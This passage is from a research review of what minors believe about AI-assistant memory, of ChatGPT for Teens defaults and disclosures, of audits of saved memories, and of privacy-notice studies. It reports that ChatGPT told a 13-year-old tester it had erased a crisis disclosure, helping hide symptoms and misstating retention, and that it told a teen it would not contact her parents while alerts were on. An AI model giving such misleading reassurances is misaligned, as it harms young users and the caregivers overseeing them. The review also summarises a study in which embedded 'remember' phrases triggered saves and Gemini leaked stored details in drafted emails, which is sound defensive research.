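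In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) saw a similar gap between recall and retention in commercial AI toys. Eight children aged 6 to 11 played with three talking soft toys made by Curio. One girl, Nina, asked a toy for a story and then told it to continue. It went silent or asked what she would like to do today, as if the conversation were just starting. She shook it, asked whether it was awake and concluded, "this thing does not work." Meanwhile, Curio's mobile app was recording what the children said, and the researchers used its logs as data.

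### Where wrong models come from

*Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) argues that children's mental models of conversational agents depend partly on their goals and on what has worked for them before. This would help explain why a wrong model can last. If a child has always seen a blank screen after closing a chat, they have no reason to doubt that closing it clears everything.

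A child could base her idea of an assistant's memory on human memory, the physical device or the chat window. Each idea would lead her to do something different about a remark she regrets. The predictions in the table follow from these ideas, but researchers have tested few of them on children.

| Basis of the model | What the child expects | How she tries to remove a remark | What she overlooks |
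|---|---|---|---|
| Human memory | Small things fade, and a loyal listener keeps secrets | Asks the assistant to forget it, or waits | Exact copies, which do not fade |
| The device | Her words are inside the speaker, toy or phone | Unplugs, hides or breaks the device | Copies held by the company |
| The chat window | A new chat starts from nothing | Closes the chat and opens another | Saved memories and the stored transcript |

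The best-supported view is that children think an assistant remembers the way a person does. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, found 20 studies in which children applied social scripts to chatbots, treating them as friends, parents, teachers or romantic partners. A child who treats a chatbot as a friend may expect it to forget small things and keep secrets. One Scottish girl wondered how Alexa could know so much "if she's 6," as though it had been learning since birth.

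The review also covers eight studies in which children knew that the chatbot was a machine but set that aside to play. So a researcher can't find out which mental model a child uses by asking whether Alexa is alive, because the child may correctly say no and still expect Alexa to keep a secret as a friend would.

Children who assume that an assistant remembers the way a person does can become either more open or more guarded, depending on what sort of person they have in mind. The Scottish children who thought of Alexa as discreet confided in it, while those who thought of it as a gossip did not. Teenagers can have a more realistic version of the worry about gossip. In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025), adolescents discussed ScribeBot, an imaginary AI tool that takes notes during a medical visit. One of them feared that it would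 write something down and that the doctor would read it and tell the patient's parents. This is much closer to how information from a real system would reach a parent, because it involves a lasting written record and a person with a reason to pass it on.

Evidence for the device model is weaker. When the Scottish children explained how smart speakers work, some mentioned hard drives, and one older boy described Alexa looking things up in "my personal Alexa database." Others said that if strangers could listen, they would break the speaker or throw it out of the window. That would make sense whether they wanted to destroy recordings inside it or just stop it from listening, so the remark doesn't show where they thought their words were. Another boy said he would give his Google Home to a friend, which would be odd if he believed it contained everything he had said.

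Andries and Robertson's interview guide suggested asking children whether Alexa would still remember them if the speaker needed replacing. This is a good question for separating these possibilities, because a child who thinks the memory is in the speaker should say no, while a child who knows that the company keeps the data should say that it might. They don't report any answers in their written findings.

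Some children were badly wrong about how an assistant works, but their beliefs would still lead them to behave sensibly. One interviewee believed that people at computers listen to each request and type in what Alexa says. A child who believes this will expect a stranger to hear her. Staff can review recordings, so she would be better prepared than a child who understood speech recognition and assumed that no human was involved.

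### What adults believe about chatbot memory

The clearest evidence for the chat-window model comes from adults. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese adults aged 19 to 27, most of them university-educated, about memory in chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, and found four mental models. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means inserting stored text into the context window.)

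Some participants believed that memory lasts only as long as the conversation. "The LLM's memory can only be maintained in the same dialogue window," one said. Zhang and colleagues report that users who believe this start a new chat to "reset" an assistant stuck on a bad instruction. This often works, but if persistent memory is on, information from the old conversation can still come back.

Others thought that the model remembered them because the company trained it on their conversations. They had confused training with memory, which ChatGPT handles separately. This mistake tends to increase worry, since it implies that personal details become a permanent part of a model that everyone uses.

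A third group, often people with some technical background, thought of memory as active processing. One participant described the system analyzing a conversation to "extract what points it needs to remember" and storing them separately. This is a good description of saved memory. The last group said they didn't know how memory worked, and Zhang and colleagues found this across all kinds of participants. One person was unsure whether a memory function existed, and even an AI researcher had never used it.

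The belief that ChatGPT's memory ends with the chat was correct until 2024, and it is still roughly correct for a user who has turned memory off. People who learned how chatbots work before 2024 may not have noticed the change. A 16-year-old who began using ChatGPT at 13 could easily still hold the old belief.

Other adults make the opposite error. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who referred to earlier conversations as if the model had access to them. One asked it to repeat an instruction they had given before, and the model replied that it was "stateless" and kept nothing from one interaction to the next. This was accurate about what the model could use, but a user could take it to mean that no record existed, when the exchange had in fact been stored and was later quoted in the paper.

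Adults also have mixed ideas about deletion. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants suggested using the settings, contacting customer support, deleting the account, closing the browser or asking the chatbot to delete the conversation. The last two fit the chat-window and human-memory models. But 15 of the women believed the company would probably keep copies whatever they did. One said she would type "Delete" into the prompt without much confidence that it had worked.

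These women were unsure how deletion works and suspicious about the result. The Scottish children, by contrast, seem to have been very suspicious of strangers but largely unaware that the company had a record. The studies covered different questions and products, so the contrast is only suggestive. Interviews with adults also can't show how common any of these mental models is among minors. But they do make it unsafe to assume that a teenager understands chatbot memory just because she uses chatbots all the time.

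### What researchers have not yet asked minors

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 studied questions close to persistent memory in chatbots but did not quite ask about it. In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), first, sixth and seventh graders used a chatbot designed for children, and about half said they would tell it a secret. Ben, a seventh grader, refused "because this is AI and I don't trust it," and his classmate Lucas called it untrustworthy and weird. Neither mentioned what the chatbot would keep, and a child could distrust a chatbot's answers while assuming that it forgets everything.

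All 14 adolescents in *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) wanted a mental-health chatbot to store past conversations in some form. One wanted to reread its advice and keep following the steps. Another sometimes deleted ChatGPT conversations out of embarrassment at having "shared these kinds of things," and others suggested saving a copy of a conversation before deleting it from the platform. These teenagers thought of storage as a history they could open and reread. The one who deleted chats may have believed that this removed them from OpenAI's systems and from ChatGPT's memory, or may only have wanted not to see them again.

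Dangol and colleagues came closest in subject matter. They gave children unfinished comics and asked what would happen next. In one, a toy mentions a child's secret in front of the family. In another, a toy forgets the child's friends and then offers a paid plan with more memory. The comics are a good way to get 6-year-olds talking about memory, but the child learns at the outset what the toy has remembered or forgotten, so her answers can't show what she would have expected.

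There appears to be no published study of what minors who use ChatGPT, Claude or a similar assistant think it carries from one conversation into the next. This includes whether they think that deleting a chat also removes what the assistant learned from it, or that the assistant might keep conclusions about them that they never stated. The best evidence on memory comes from children under 12 using speakers and toys, while OpenAI says that its services are for people aged 13 and over. Teenagers are the minors most likely to have an account with persistent memory, but almost nothing is known about what they think that memory contains.

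The missing study would not be difficult to run. A researcher could ask a 15-year-old to write down what ChatGPT would know about her if she opened a new chat, and then look through her saved memories and memory summary with her. The summary can leave things out, so she could be right about an item that it doesn't include. But an entry she had not expected would show where her understanding was wrong. Repeating the exercise after she deleted a chat would test whether she thinks deleting a chat also deletes what ChatGPT remembers from it.

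## What products tell young users about memory

A teenager who thinks that a chatbot forgets everything when she closes the window could learn otherwise from the product's settings, the screens shown to new users, or a message that appears when the assistant saves something about her. ChatGPT is the obvious product to check because more minors name it than any other chatbot. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 product review by the Youth AI Safety Institute, cites a survey in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots and 40% mentioned ChatGPT.

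The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. On the summary page of its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute discloses that some of its funding comes from companies whose products it evaluates.

### What is on by default

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a collection of settings, safeguards and interface features rather than a separate app, and OpenAI turns it on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. A teenager can use it alone or link her account to a parent's. The table compares these two arrangements with the rules that Google published in May 2022 for children's voice recordings on Google Assistant, its older voice assistant.

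| | ChatGPT, no linked parent | ChatGPT, linked parent | Google Assistant, child's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Memory on (US test accounts) | Saved memories on where available; may be off in some regions | Saving of voice recordings off |
| Who can change it | The teenager | The parent only, while the accounts are linked | A parent, by signing in to the child's account |
| What the young user sees | Welcome screens; memory settings | The same, plus the parent's choices, which she cannot change | A privacy notice written for parents |
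| Use for training | On by default; she can opt out | On by default; the parent decides | Saved recordings help improve Google's services |

A linked parent cannot read the teenager's chats, so the parent has to decide about memory without seeing the conversations it draws on. Either can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the teenager's settings.

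OpenAI and others describe the parent's memory switch in different ways. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* told parents that with memory off, ChatGPT "won’t save and use memories when responding." The current help page calls the switch "Reference saved memories" and says it controls whether ChatGPT can use saved memories, but doesn't mention saving new ones. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* says the switch controls personalization based on the teenager's past conversations. That description is broader than OpenAI's label, but it fits the older controls, where turning off saved memories also turns off chat-history memory. A parent who read only the label could easily think the switch didn't cover past chats.

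Engadget advises parents to turn memory off. It quotes Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, who counts memory among "the most attachment-driving design features" of ChatGPT. But in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for the institute on the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky argued that such controls do little for most families, because social media had shown that parents often find them confusing or never start using them. If they are right, whether memory is on by default matters far more than whether parents can turn it off.

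The default for model training has been harder to establish. In early August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed "Improve the model for everyone" as off for linked teenagers. By late November, the help page had a new title and listed the setting as enabled. A sample screen in the original announcement also shows training on, but it shows image generation off, which OpenAI lists as on by default, so the screen may show a hypothetical family's choices rather than the defaults. The institute's October review found that OpenAI may train on teenagers' chats unless the teenager or a parent opts out, so the current default is on. OpenAI may have changed the setting after early August or corrected an error on the page. Either way, a parent who checked the page in early August could reasonably still believe that training is off.

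Memory can also carry over when a teen account becomes an adult one. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the company gives about a week's notice, then removes the teen protections and ends the link to the parent. Other account settings stay the same, and OpenAI does not mention clearing chats or memories at that point. Someone who joined at 13 could therefore turn 18 with an assistant that still draws on five years of chats and memories.

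Google's rules for children's recordings are more protective by default and more specific about what happens to the data. If a parent opts in, Google may store a recording of each interaction with the child's account, plus the few seconds before it. When someone uses the children's features without an opted-in account, Google says it processes the recording to answer the request and then immediately deletes it. But the notice covers only audio, so the assistant could still remember facts about a child after all her recordings were deleted. The notice also doesn't cover Gemini, Google's current assistant.

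*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports that memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Replika, a companion app whose chatbot acts as a friend or partner. It names Mistral's assistant as the exception. These defaults are for ordinary accounts. A company could set a different default for minors, but a teenager who gives a false age gets the ordinary account.

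### Five welcome screens

New users of ChatGPT for Teens see five pop-up screens. The institute lists their titles:

- "About your ChatGPT experience"
- "Learn it your way"
- "Create images worth sharing"
- "Personalize ChatGPT"
- "Support your wellbeing"

None of the screen titles mentions memory. The fourth screen invites the teenager to choose a color and a voice, and the fifth explains that ChatGPT takes extra care with sensitive topics and may remind her to take a break. If any screen explains memory, it must be one of the first three, most plausibly "About your ChatGPT experience." OpenAI's descriptions make this unlikely. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the screens as an introduction to learning and safety features, and OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, says they cover tools and settings for "learning, creativity, and everyday life." Neither page mentions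 the assistant's memory.

The word "personalize" on the fourth screen may mislead, because there it means picking a color and a voice, while the "Personalization" menu in the settings contains the memory controls. A teenager who has just picked a color has little reason to suspect that this menu also holds a summary of what ChatGPT has learned about her.

Some teenagers never see the welcome screens. If OpenAI's age-prediction system moves an existing account into the teen experience, the user gets an email and a prompt to verify her age instead. Others can stay in the adult version if they registered with a false age. The institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and used them as middle-school students would for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats. ChatGPT's replies mentioned that the user was 13, but the accounts never switched to the teen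 experience. Many of the British children in Revealing Reality's study had given an app a false date of birth, so this is probably a common way to miss the screens.

OpenAI's side-by-side comparison of adult and teen protections, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, has no row for memory or model training, though it covers advertising, health records, safe search and the video app Sora, among others. This is probably because there is little difference to report. The institute found that, with few exceptions, teenagers get the same privacy protections as adults.

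### Messages during a conversation

OpenAI uses just-in-time notices, which appear at the moment of collection or use, but mostly for purposes other than explaining memory. Before some image uploads, a reminder asks the teenager to check for sensitive information. It would not tell her how long OpenAI keeps the image or whether ChatGPT might bring it up later. The institute also looked for a "check before sharing" warning that the BBC had described, but its testers could not make it appear by typing personal and sensitive details into their teen accounts.

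ChatGPT has used a short "memory updated" message to show that it has saved something. This is a sensible design because the message arrives while the user still knows what she just typed. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, an audit of health information in ChatGPT's memory, reports that in its own trials the message did not appear every time ChatGPT saved something. An unreliable notice may be worse than none for a teenager who has learned to watch for it, since she will take its absence to mean that ChatGPT saved nothing.

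OpenAI also tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, and that teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's can ask which parental controls apply. This may be the most natural way to find out for a teenager who would never open a settings menu, but the answer depends on how she asks. Jarin and colleagues found that indirect, adversarial prompts could draw out stored details about health and harmful preferences that a direct question might miss.

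ChatGPT also tells users about its memory during emotional conversations. On an account registered to a 13-year-old, one of the institute's testers described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages. The tester then claimed it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget everything and tell no one. ChatGPT replied, "Okay, I've removed those disclosures from memory," and recommended that the user talk to an adult.

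The institute treats this as a safety failure because OpenAI's rules for users under 18 say that the assistant should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver. The reply is also a poor retention disclosure. At most it describes the removal of saved memories, and according to OpenAI's help page, deleting a saved memory leaves the information in past conversations. A 13-year-old would probably think it was all gone. The institute wants OpenAI to treat a request to erase a crisis disclosure as a safety event, which might mean keeping more information. Making the reply more accurate would only require mentioning that the chat still existed.

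In another conversation, on a 16-year-old's account linked to a parent, ChatGPT said that it would not contact her parents. The institute notes that parental notifications were on at the time, so the statement was misleading even if the chatbot itself never sends the alerts.

### Why the institute rated data use "High risk"

The institute gave ChatGPT for Teens a "High risk" rating for its use of data. For this part of the review, its affiliate Common Sense Privacy had to read more than 31 official OpenAI policies, as well as blog posts and marketing materials. Few 14-year-olds will read even one of those policies. OpenAI offered no clear disclosure, or had made no commitment in a legal document, on over a third of the criteria. It also has no separate privacy policy for teenagers.

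One reason for the rating is that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations by default, and opting out does not remove anything that has already gone into a model. Another is that OpenAI doesn't verify the parental permission it requires, so a teenager can open an account without involving a parent.

Personalized ads in ChatGPT can draw on a user's chats, ChatGPT's replies and memory. OpenAI says it does not currently show ads to teenagers, and the institute saw none on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, although ChatGPT's replies often recommended products with photos, prices and links. But the settings for personalized ads and marketing measurement were on by default when the testers created their teen accounts. The institute objects that OpenAI's promise appears in help articles and not in its legal documents, and that it depends on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers.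 A 15-year-old who registered as an adult can see ads, and OpenAI may use what she has told ChatGPT about herself to help select them.

The institute was also unsure how well OpenAI protects sensitive details in training data. A company blog post describes a filter that removes names, addresses, phone numbers, birth dates, passwords and a few similar identifiers, but the institute could not establish whether OpenAI had committed to using the filter on what users type. The list also does not cover health or precise location. For example, the filter could remove a girl's name from a chat about her panic attacks but keep what she wrote about them.

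Several of these criticisms concern promises OpenAI has not made, but the lack of a promise not to do something does not show that OpenAI does it. The rating combines these missing promises with practices the testers observed, such as the defaults. Whatever OpenAI does, a missing statement is a problem for a teenager trying to find out what happens to her words.

### What ChatGPT saved about adults

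Two audits from 2026 examined what memory features had saved about users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used records from 80 adults in the United States, Europe and elsewhere, all regular ChatGPT users, who had requested copies of their data and donated them to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them, 96% without a detectable request from the user. The other 84 memories followed requests from 25 people.

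The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to sort the entries by content. It classed 28% as containing personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 7% as belonging to the law's "special categories," which include health, religion and ethnic origin. These percentages understate how many people had sensitive information in memory, because one person may have a few sensitive entries among dozens of ordinary ones. Among participants, 54% had at least one special-category entry, and 35% had health information in memory.

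These figures contradict OpenAI's statement that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. Seven percent of 2,050 is about 140 entries, so even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive data, ChatGPT would have saved around 60 such entries without being asked. The exact number is uncertain because GPT-4o, which labeled the personal data, agreed with the human annotators on only 74% of a sample.

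Legal categories leave out much of what a teenager might not want remembered. The researchers also looked for entries about a person's inner life, which made up 52% of memories. Most of these recorded desires, such as goals and preferences, while 14% recorded emotions. One entry noted that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family." GPT-4o's labels were more reliable here, agreeing with the annotators 93% of the time. ChatGPT seems to have favored lasting traits over passing moods, in line with its rules. This is not obviously reassuring for a 14-year-old, whose goals and beliefs may last only one school year, while a 40-year-old's would be fairly stable.

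Most entries were faithful to what users had written. 77% restated or summarized something in the user's full history, 14% were logical inferences from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. When one participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana," ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the same kind of inference could record a question a teenager asked for a friend as a fact about the teenager. The full history included earlier memories, so one mistaken entry could count as support for the next. Some apparent errors came from uploaded files that the judging model did not have.

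### Health information in memory

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* examined a different and larger group of 1,057 people from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. The researchers found saved memories for 766 of them, 7,051 in all, and had a language model check each memory for health information.

The study reports that 41% of the memories contained health disclosures, which is almost certainly too high. Most of the flagged entries (62%) were in a category for age, gender or occupation given as context for a health question. The same model also scored every entry for privacy risk and gave 82% the lowest score, which the researchers defined as containing no personal health data or only general information. The two results are inconsistent, and if the risk scores are more accurate, about 18% of memories held personal health information.

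The audit's figures do not support its claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. High or extreme risk scores went to 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memories. The form of the information did change. In one example, rewritten with invented details to protect the user, a question about symptoms became a note that the person "experiences a persistent dry cough." The note lacks the date and context of the original conversation, and ChatGPT may still treat it as current after the cough has gone.

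The youngest age group in both audits was 18 to 24, so neither included minors. Participants were also willing to download their ChatGPT histories and give them to researchers, so they may have been less private than average, or may have already deleted what embarrassed them. The audits are good evidence of how ChatGPT's memory worked on adult accounts, but they can't show how often ChatGPT stores something about a teenager's health, family or crushes. Still, OpenAI gives teenagers much the same memory settings as adults, so there is no good reason to assume that ChatGPT saves only what teenagers ask it to.

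### Stored information that users cannot see

The audits of donated records could count only the entries those records contained. Jarin and colleagues tested for information that an assistant could use but did not show. In June and July 2026, they created two invented people with details from 83 types of personal information, including health and finances, and chose unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess. They gave these details in conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika and questioned each assistant later, in about 3,800 sessions in total.

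On average, the memory that users could view contained about 20% less personal information than the assistants had stored. For ChatGPT, this fits OpenAI's statement that the memory summary may leave things out. But a teenager who finds nothing in the summary about her parents' divorce could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT hasn't stored anything about it. When the researchers deleted the memories, most of the details disappeared, but all five assistants still revealed some, including details about health and self-harm.

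In another experiment, the researchers pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember" or "save this," as an email or a set of notes might, and then asked for help with an ordinary task. Copilot stored 25% more personal information, and Claude 15% more, than in conversations without such phrases. A student who pastes a teacher's email beginning "Remember to bring your medical form" could unintentionally cause the assistant to save a memory.

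In a further trial, Gemini wrote emails on the user's behalf and disclosed 31.9% of the stored details to an outside recipient. The researchers present this as a demonstration that such leaks are possible. The percentage is not an estimate of how often real emails leak stored details, because the experiment used only two invented people and was designed to provoke disclosure. The study included no real users, and therefore no minors.

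### Who is in control

When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, it told users, "You're in control," and its memory help page still used similar wording around February 2026. OpenAI based this claim on users' ability to view memories, delete them and switch the feature off, all of which they could do. The help page also said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* therefore goes a little too far when it treats the high share of memories saved without a request as a refutation of OpenAI's claim. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* concludes more carefully that the practice was consistent with OpenAI's policy, but that users influenced memory mainly through what they said and seldom by deciding to save it.

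Users therefore have some control over memory, but it comes after the fact and requires them to know that memory exists, suspect that it contains something and find the right menu. An adult who reads technology news might manage this. A 13-year-old starts with memory on, sees welcome screens about colors and study tools, and may get no message when ChatGPT saves something. If her account is linked to a parent's, she cannot switch memory off herself, though she can unlink the accounts.

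By September 2026, OpenAI had made the memory summary the default view in place of the older list of separate entries, though users could still switch back. The summary may be easier to read, and it is probably more useful to most teenagers than a list of 200 notes. But it is harder to check than the older list, which let them read every saved memory one by one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that the file users can download no longer appears to contain the memory entries, so outsiders cannot repeat either audit in the same way on the system teenagers use now.

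## Which retention notices children can understand

A company explaining an assistant's memory to a 9-year-old has to decide what to tell her, when, in what form, and what she can do about it. Researchers have often asked children which kinds of privacy notice they like, but have rarely checked whether a child who has seen a notice knows what the company will keep. The most detailed recent experiment on understanding tested parents instead.

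### Four design choices

Schaub, Balebako and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices*, sorted the choices in designing a privacy notice into timing, channel, modality (the form of the notice) and control. Each works differently in a conversational or voice interface.

Schaub (2019) lists six options for when to show a notice, including at setup, just in time, periodically and on demand. With persistent memory, "just in time" could mean several moments. A notice that appears before a child types lets them leave something out. If it appears when the system saves a memory, they can delete the memory while they still know what they wrote. If it appears weeks later, when the assistant uses the memory, they can see that the information lasted, and children seem to learn about these systems mainly from what they can observe. ChatGPT also revises its stored information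 about a user in the background, when the child may not be there to read a notice, so the next chance to show one is when they open the app again.

The channel is how a notice reaches the user. A primary channel is the app or device the user is already using, a secondary channel is somewhere else, such as a website, and a public channel reaches everyone nearby. On a smart speaker, the primary channel is also public. If the speaker announced that it had saved what a boy said about being bullied, his brothers might hear. In a chatbot, a company can write a fixed notice into the interface and check it once, but the assistant composes its own replies and can get them wrong, as ChatGPT did when a tester asked it to forget a crisis disclosure.

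A retention notice can be text, speech, a picture, an animation, a light or a vibration. A spoken notice has to be short enough for a child to remember, because they can't go back over it as they can with text. Retention is hard to draw because nothing visible happens when a company keeps data. An animation might work better than an icon because it could show a chat window closing while a copy stays on the company's computer.

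As for control, a blocking notice makes the user answer before she can continue, while a non-blocking one lets her carry on. A company can also put the control outside the notice, such as in a settings menu. In a conversation, the user could answer in her own words, but if a child says "don't keep that," the system has to determine whether she wants the assistant to stop mentioning it or the company to delete it. The child must also be able to use the control. A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's can't switch off ChatGPT's memory, so a notice that directed her to the switch would mislead her.

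People also stop noticing messages they see often. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which the response to a security warning had weakened by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovered after a break, and varying the warning's appearance helped. If the same happens with memory notices, children would soon stop noticing a message that appeared for every saved item. One of the audits of adults' ChatGPT records found an average of about 32 memories for each person who had any. A message that appeared only for some items would be unreliable, like ChatGPT's "memory updated" message. A regular summary of newly saved items might be a reasonable compromise, though nobody appears to have tested one with children.

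### What children preferred

Shin, Zhang-Kennedy and Hu (2026), in *Privacy Notice Design for Humanoid Social Robots in the Home*, asked 20 child-parent pairs how a small humanoid robot should signal what it was doing. The children, aged 7 to 12, sorted cards and drew their ideas. They chose notices for the robot's camera, microphone, network connection and movement. Of their 85 choices, 36.5% were lights, 21.2% were speech and 20.0% were other sounds. Children aged 7 to 9 made 14 of the 15 choices of a pose or gesture, such as the robot lifting an arm to its ear to show it was listening. The older children preferred lights and speech, which they may have known from smart speakers and tablets.

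Speech was the most popular choice for notices about the camera and microphone. One child suggested "The microphone is on, I am listening now." Another wanted the robot to ask permission before coming into a bedroom. These are good notices about what a robot is doing at the moment.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Design Privacy Notice and Controls with Children*, ran four weekly workshop sessions of about 90 minutes with five children aged 8 to 11, one of whom attended only half of them. The children criticized existing privacy notices, redesigned them, and invented new controls for their favorite apps. They liked icons, cartoon characters of about their own age, short polite questions and a "ding-dong" sound. They disliked notices that took extra steps to reach. They also liked public notices, because they and their friends used the same apps, but a public notice would be a poor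 way to tell a child what an assistant has saved about her.

The children's views on timing were less consistent. They skimmed notices at setup, found just-in-time notices useful but sometimes confusing, and became annoyed by frequent ones. "I just click OK so I can keep playing," one said. The researchers had introduced the options with a game in which they released clues at different times and through different channels, and the children tried to catch as many as possible. Liu and colleagues report only what the children preferred, and not how many clues each child caught, which would have shown which notices reached them.

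For *Children designing privacy warnings* (Dempsey, Sim and colleagues, 2021), the largest of these studies, 141 pupils aged 7 to 13 from schools around Preston, England, had 10 to 15 minutes to draw warnings for other children. The researchers told them about an invented child, either 8-year-old Logan or 11-year-old Vienna, who was about to upload a photo to Instagram or send someone a direct message. Red was the most popular color for getting attention, and the most common danger in the warnings was another person, such as a bully or a stranger. Both scenarios were about what other people might do, so this doesn't show that the pupils had forgotten about companies.

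Some of the study's advice reflects the researchers' views more than the children's. Of the children's drawings, 27 used fear, including one with what looked like a bloody knife, and 16 tried to be fun. Dempsey and colleagues advise against fear because they want children to make their own decisions. Their advice seems right for memory notices too, since a frightening one could put a child off an assistant altogether without teaching her what it keeps.

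Teenagers had more of a say in a project at the University of Nottingham. Its doctoral training center, Horizon CDT, advertised online workshops for 12- to 16-year-olds in *Calling for Participants interested in influencing the design of the internet* (2021). Participants discussed their experience with privacy tools and suggested improvements. The resulting thesis, *Testing for transparency* (Luwemba, 2025), reviews the privacy notices that online services show children and uses sessions with young people and interface designers to imagine better ones. In an outline of the project, Luwemba noted that companies were moving toward graphics, short notices and similar formats, although the evidence that these make policies clearer was mixed.

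### What the children showed they understood

None of the workshop, robot or drawing studies gave children a notice and then tested what they had learned from it. A few findings are still relevant to understanding, mostly as examples of misreading.

Children in the workshop did best with yes/no controls, which they found simple, but some misunderstood what they were choosing. When a notice requested camera access for the taxi app Uber, three girls chose "do not allow" because Uber drivers are strangers. Being wary of strangers is a sound safety rule, but the choice was about the app's access to the camera. Another child preferred to let an app keep access "only while using" it, but could explain this only by saying, "I just feel like that." One child took "cookies" to mean the food. These children had already learned about digital privacy together, so a typical 8-year-old would probably do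 no better.

The drawings show whether children can compose a warning, but a child who can't might still understand one. Dempsey and colleagues looked for three parts: something to get attention, an explanation of the risk, and an instruction. Only 37 of the 150 drawings they analyzed had all three, and just under half explained the risk. A retention notice consists mostly of explanation, the part these children often left out. The children may have run out of time, or assumed that "stop" was enough. Dempsey and colleagues did not test whether their guidelines help children, leaving that to future work.

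Shin and colleagues conclude that notices built into a robot's body strengthen children's comprehension of privacy, but they report preferences, not comprehension scores. Some of the preferences would not work as signals. One child chose blue "because I like blue," which doesn't help another child understand what a blue light means. A more basic problem is that a light can show that a microphone is on, but the recording may still exist after the light goes out. A child could easily take the dark light to mean that nothing was kept.

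Children's preferences among notices are worth knowing, since a child learns nothing from a notice she ignores. But preferences can't replace a test of comprehension, because even adults are poor judges of whether they have understood a privacy notice.

### Six versions of a policy for parents

Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 American parents of 3- to 8-year-olds to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app called KidsZone. Each parent saw one of six versions of its privacy policy, chosen at random. All six contained the same full text, which parents had to scroll through. Some added highlighting, plain-language explanations, or short pages that parents had to stay on for at least five seconds. One followed the full text with seven illustrated slides on the main points.

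The parents then answered six multiple-choice questions without looking back, and needed five correct answers to pass. In three versions, parents who failed reviewed the material and retook the quiz, and those who failed twice could not consent.

| Design | Median time on policy, first time | Passed first quiz | Passed second quiz, of those who retook it | Felt the process was a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
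| Plain text | 10 seconds | 17.4% | No retake | 17.4% |
| Highlighted text | 8 seconds | 19.1% | No retake | 19.1% |
| Highlighted text with explanations | 39 seconds | 20.8% | 18.4% | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then slides | 70 seconds | 41.7% | 21.4% | 31.2% |
| Highlighted text in timed sections | 55 seconds | 30.6% | No retake | 24.5% |
| Timed sections with explanations | 51 seconds | 14.5% | 34.0% | 43.6% |

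Parents who saw the slides did best on the first attempt, but most of them still failed. With about 50 parents per version, the experiment was too small to rank the versions reliably. After correction for multiple comparisons, no version clearly beat plain text, and the only reliable difference was between the slides and the timed sections with explanations. If the slides helped, the experiment can't show whether it was because parents saw the main points twice, because of the pictures, or because of the enforced pauses.

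Two-thirds of the parents who retook the quiz improved their score, though some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions again. Across the three versions with a retake, fewer than half of the parents (67 of 151) eventually passed. Yet 85.4% of all the parents agreed afterward that they understood the app's privacy terms.

No quiz question covered how long the company would keep data. The company addressed this in one sentence of the policy, promising to keep children's data "only as long as necessary for the activity, security, or legal requirements." A parent who read that still wouldn't know whether it meant a week or ten years. The easiest question was about how to get a child's data deleted, which 78.2% answered correctly. The wrong options included clearing the browser history and reporting the child to moderators, so some parents may have found the right answer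 by elimination.

### What a parent's consent shows

In the three versions without a retake, parents could consent whatever their quiz score. Of those who failed, 97.3% consented (107 of 110), compared with 96.9% of those who passed (31 of 32). A company that recorded only consent couldn't tell which parents had passed.

The parents did not necessarily make a bad decision, since the policy was fairly ordinary and a parent who understood every word might reasonably have accepted it. The choice was also hypothetical, because the researchers had paid the parents to give feedback on an app their children weren't going to use. Parents might read more carefully when a real child's conversations are at stake, or less carefully when the child wants their attention. The results also call for caution because 914 of the 1,207 people who began the study did not finish it, although most of them left near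 the start.

The result does undermine the idea that a parent's agreement can make up for a child's lack of understanding. If a mother has spent ten seconds on a policy and misunderstood it, she can't explain it to her 8-year-old. On ChatGPT, a linked parent also decides whether a teenager's assistant uses saved memories, a setting that is harder to understand than much of what KidsZone did. A father who thinks turning memory off deletes his daughter's chats may turn it off and tell her they are gone.

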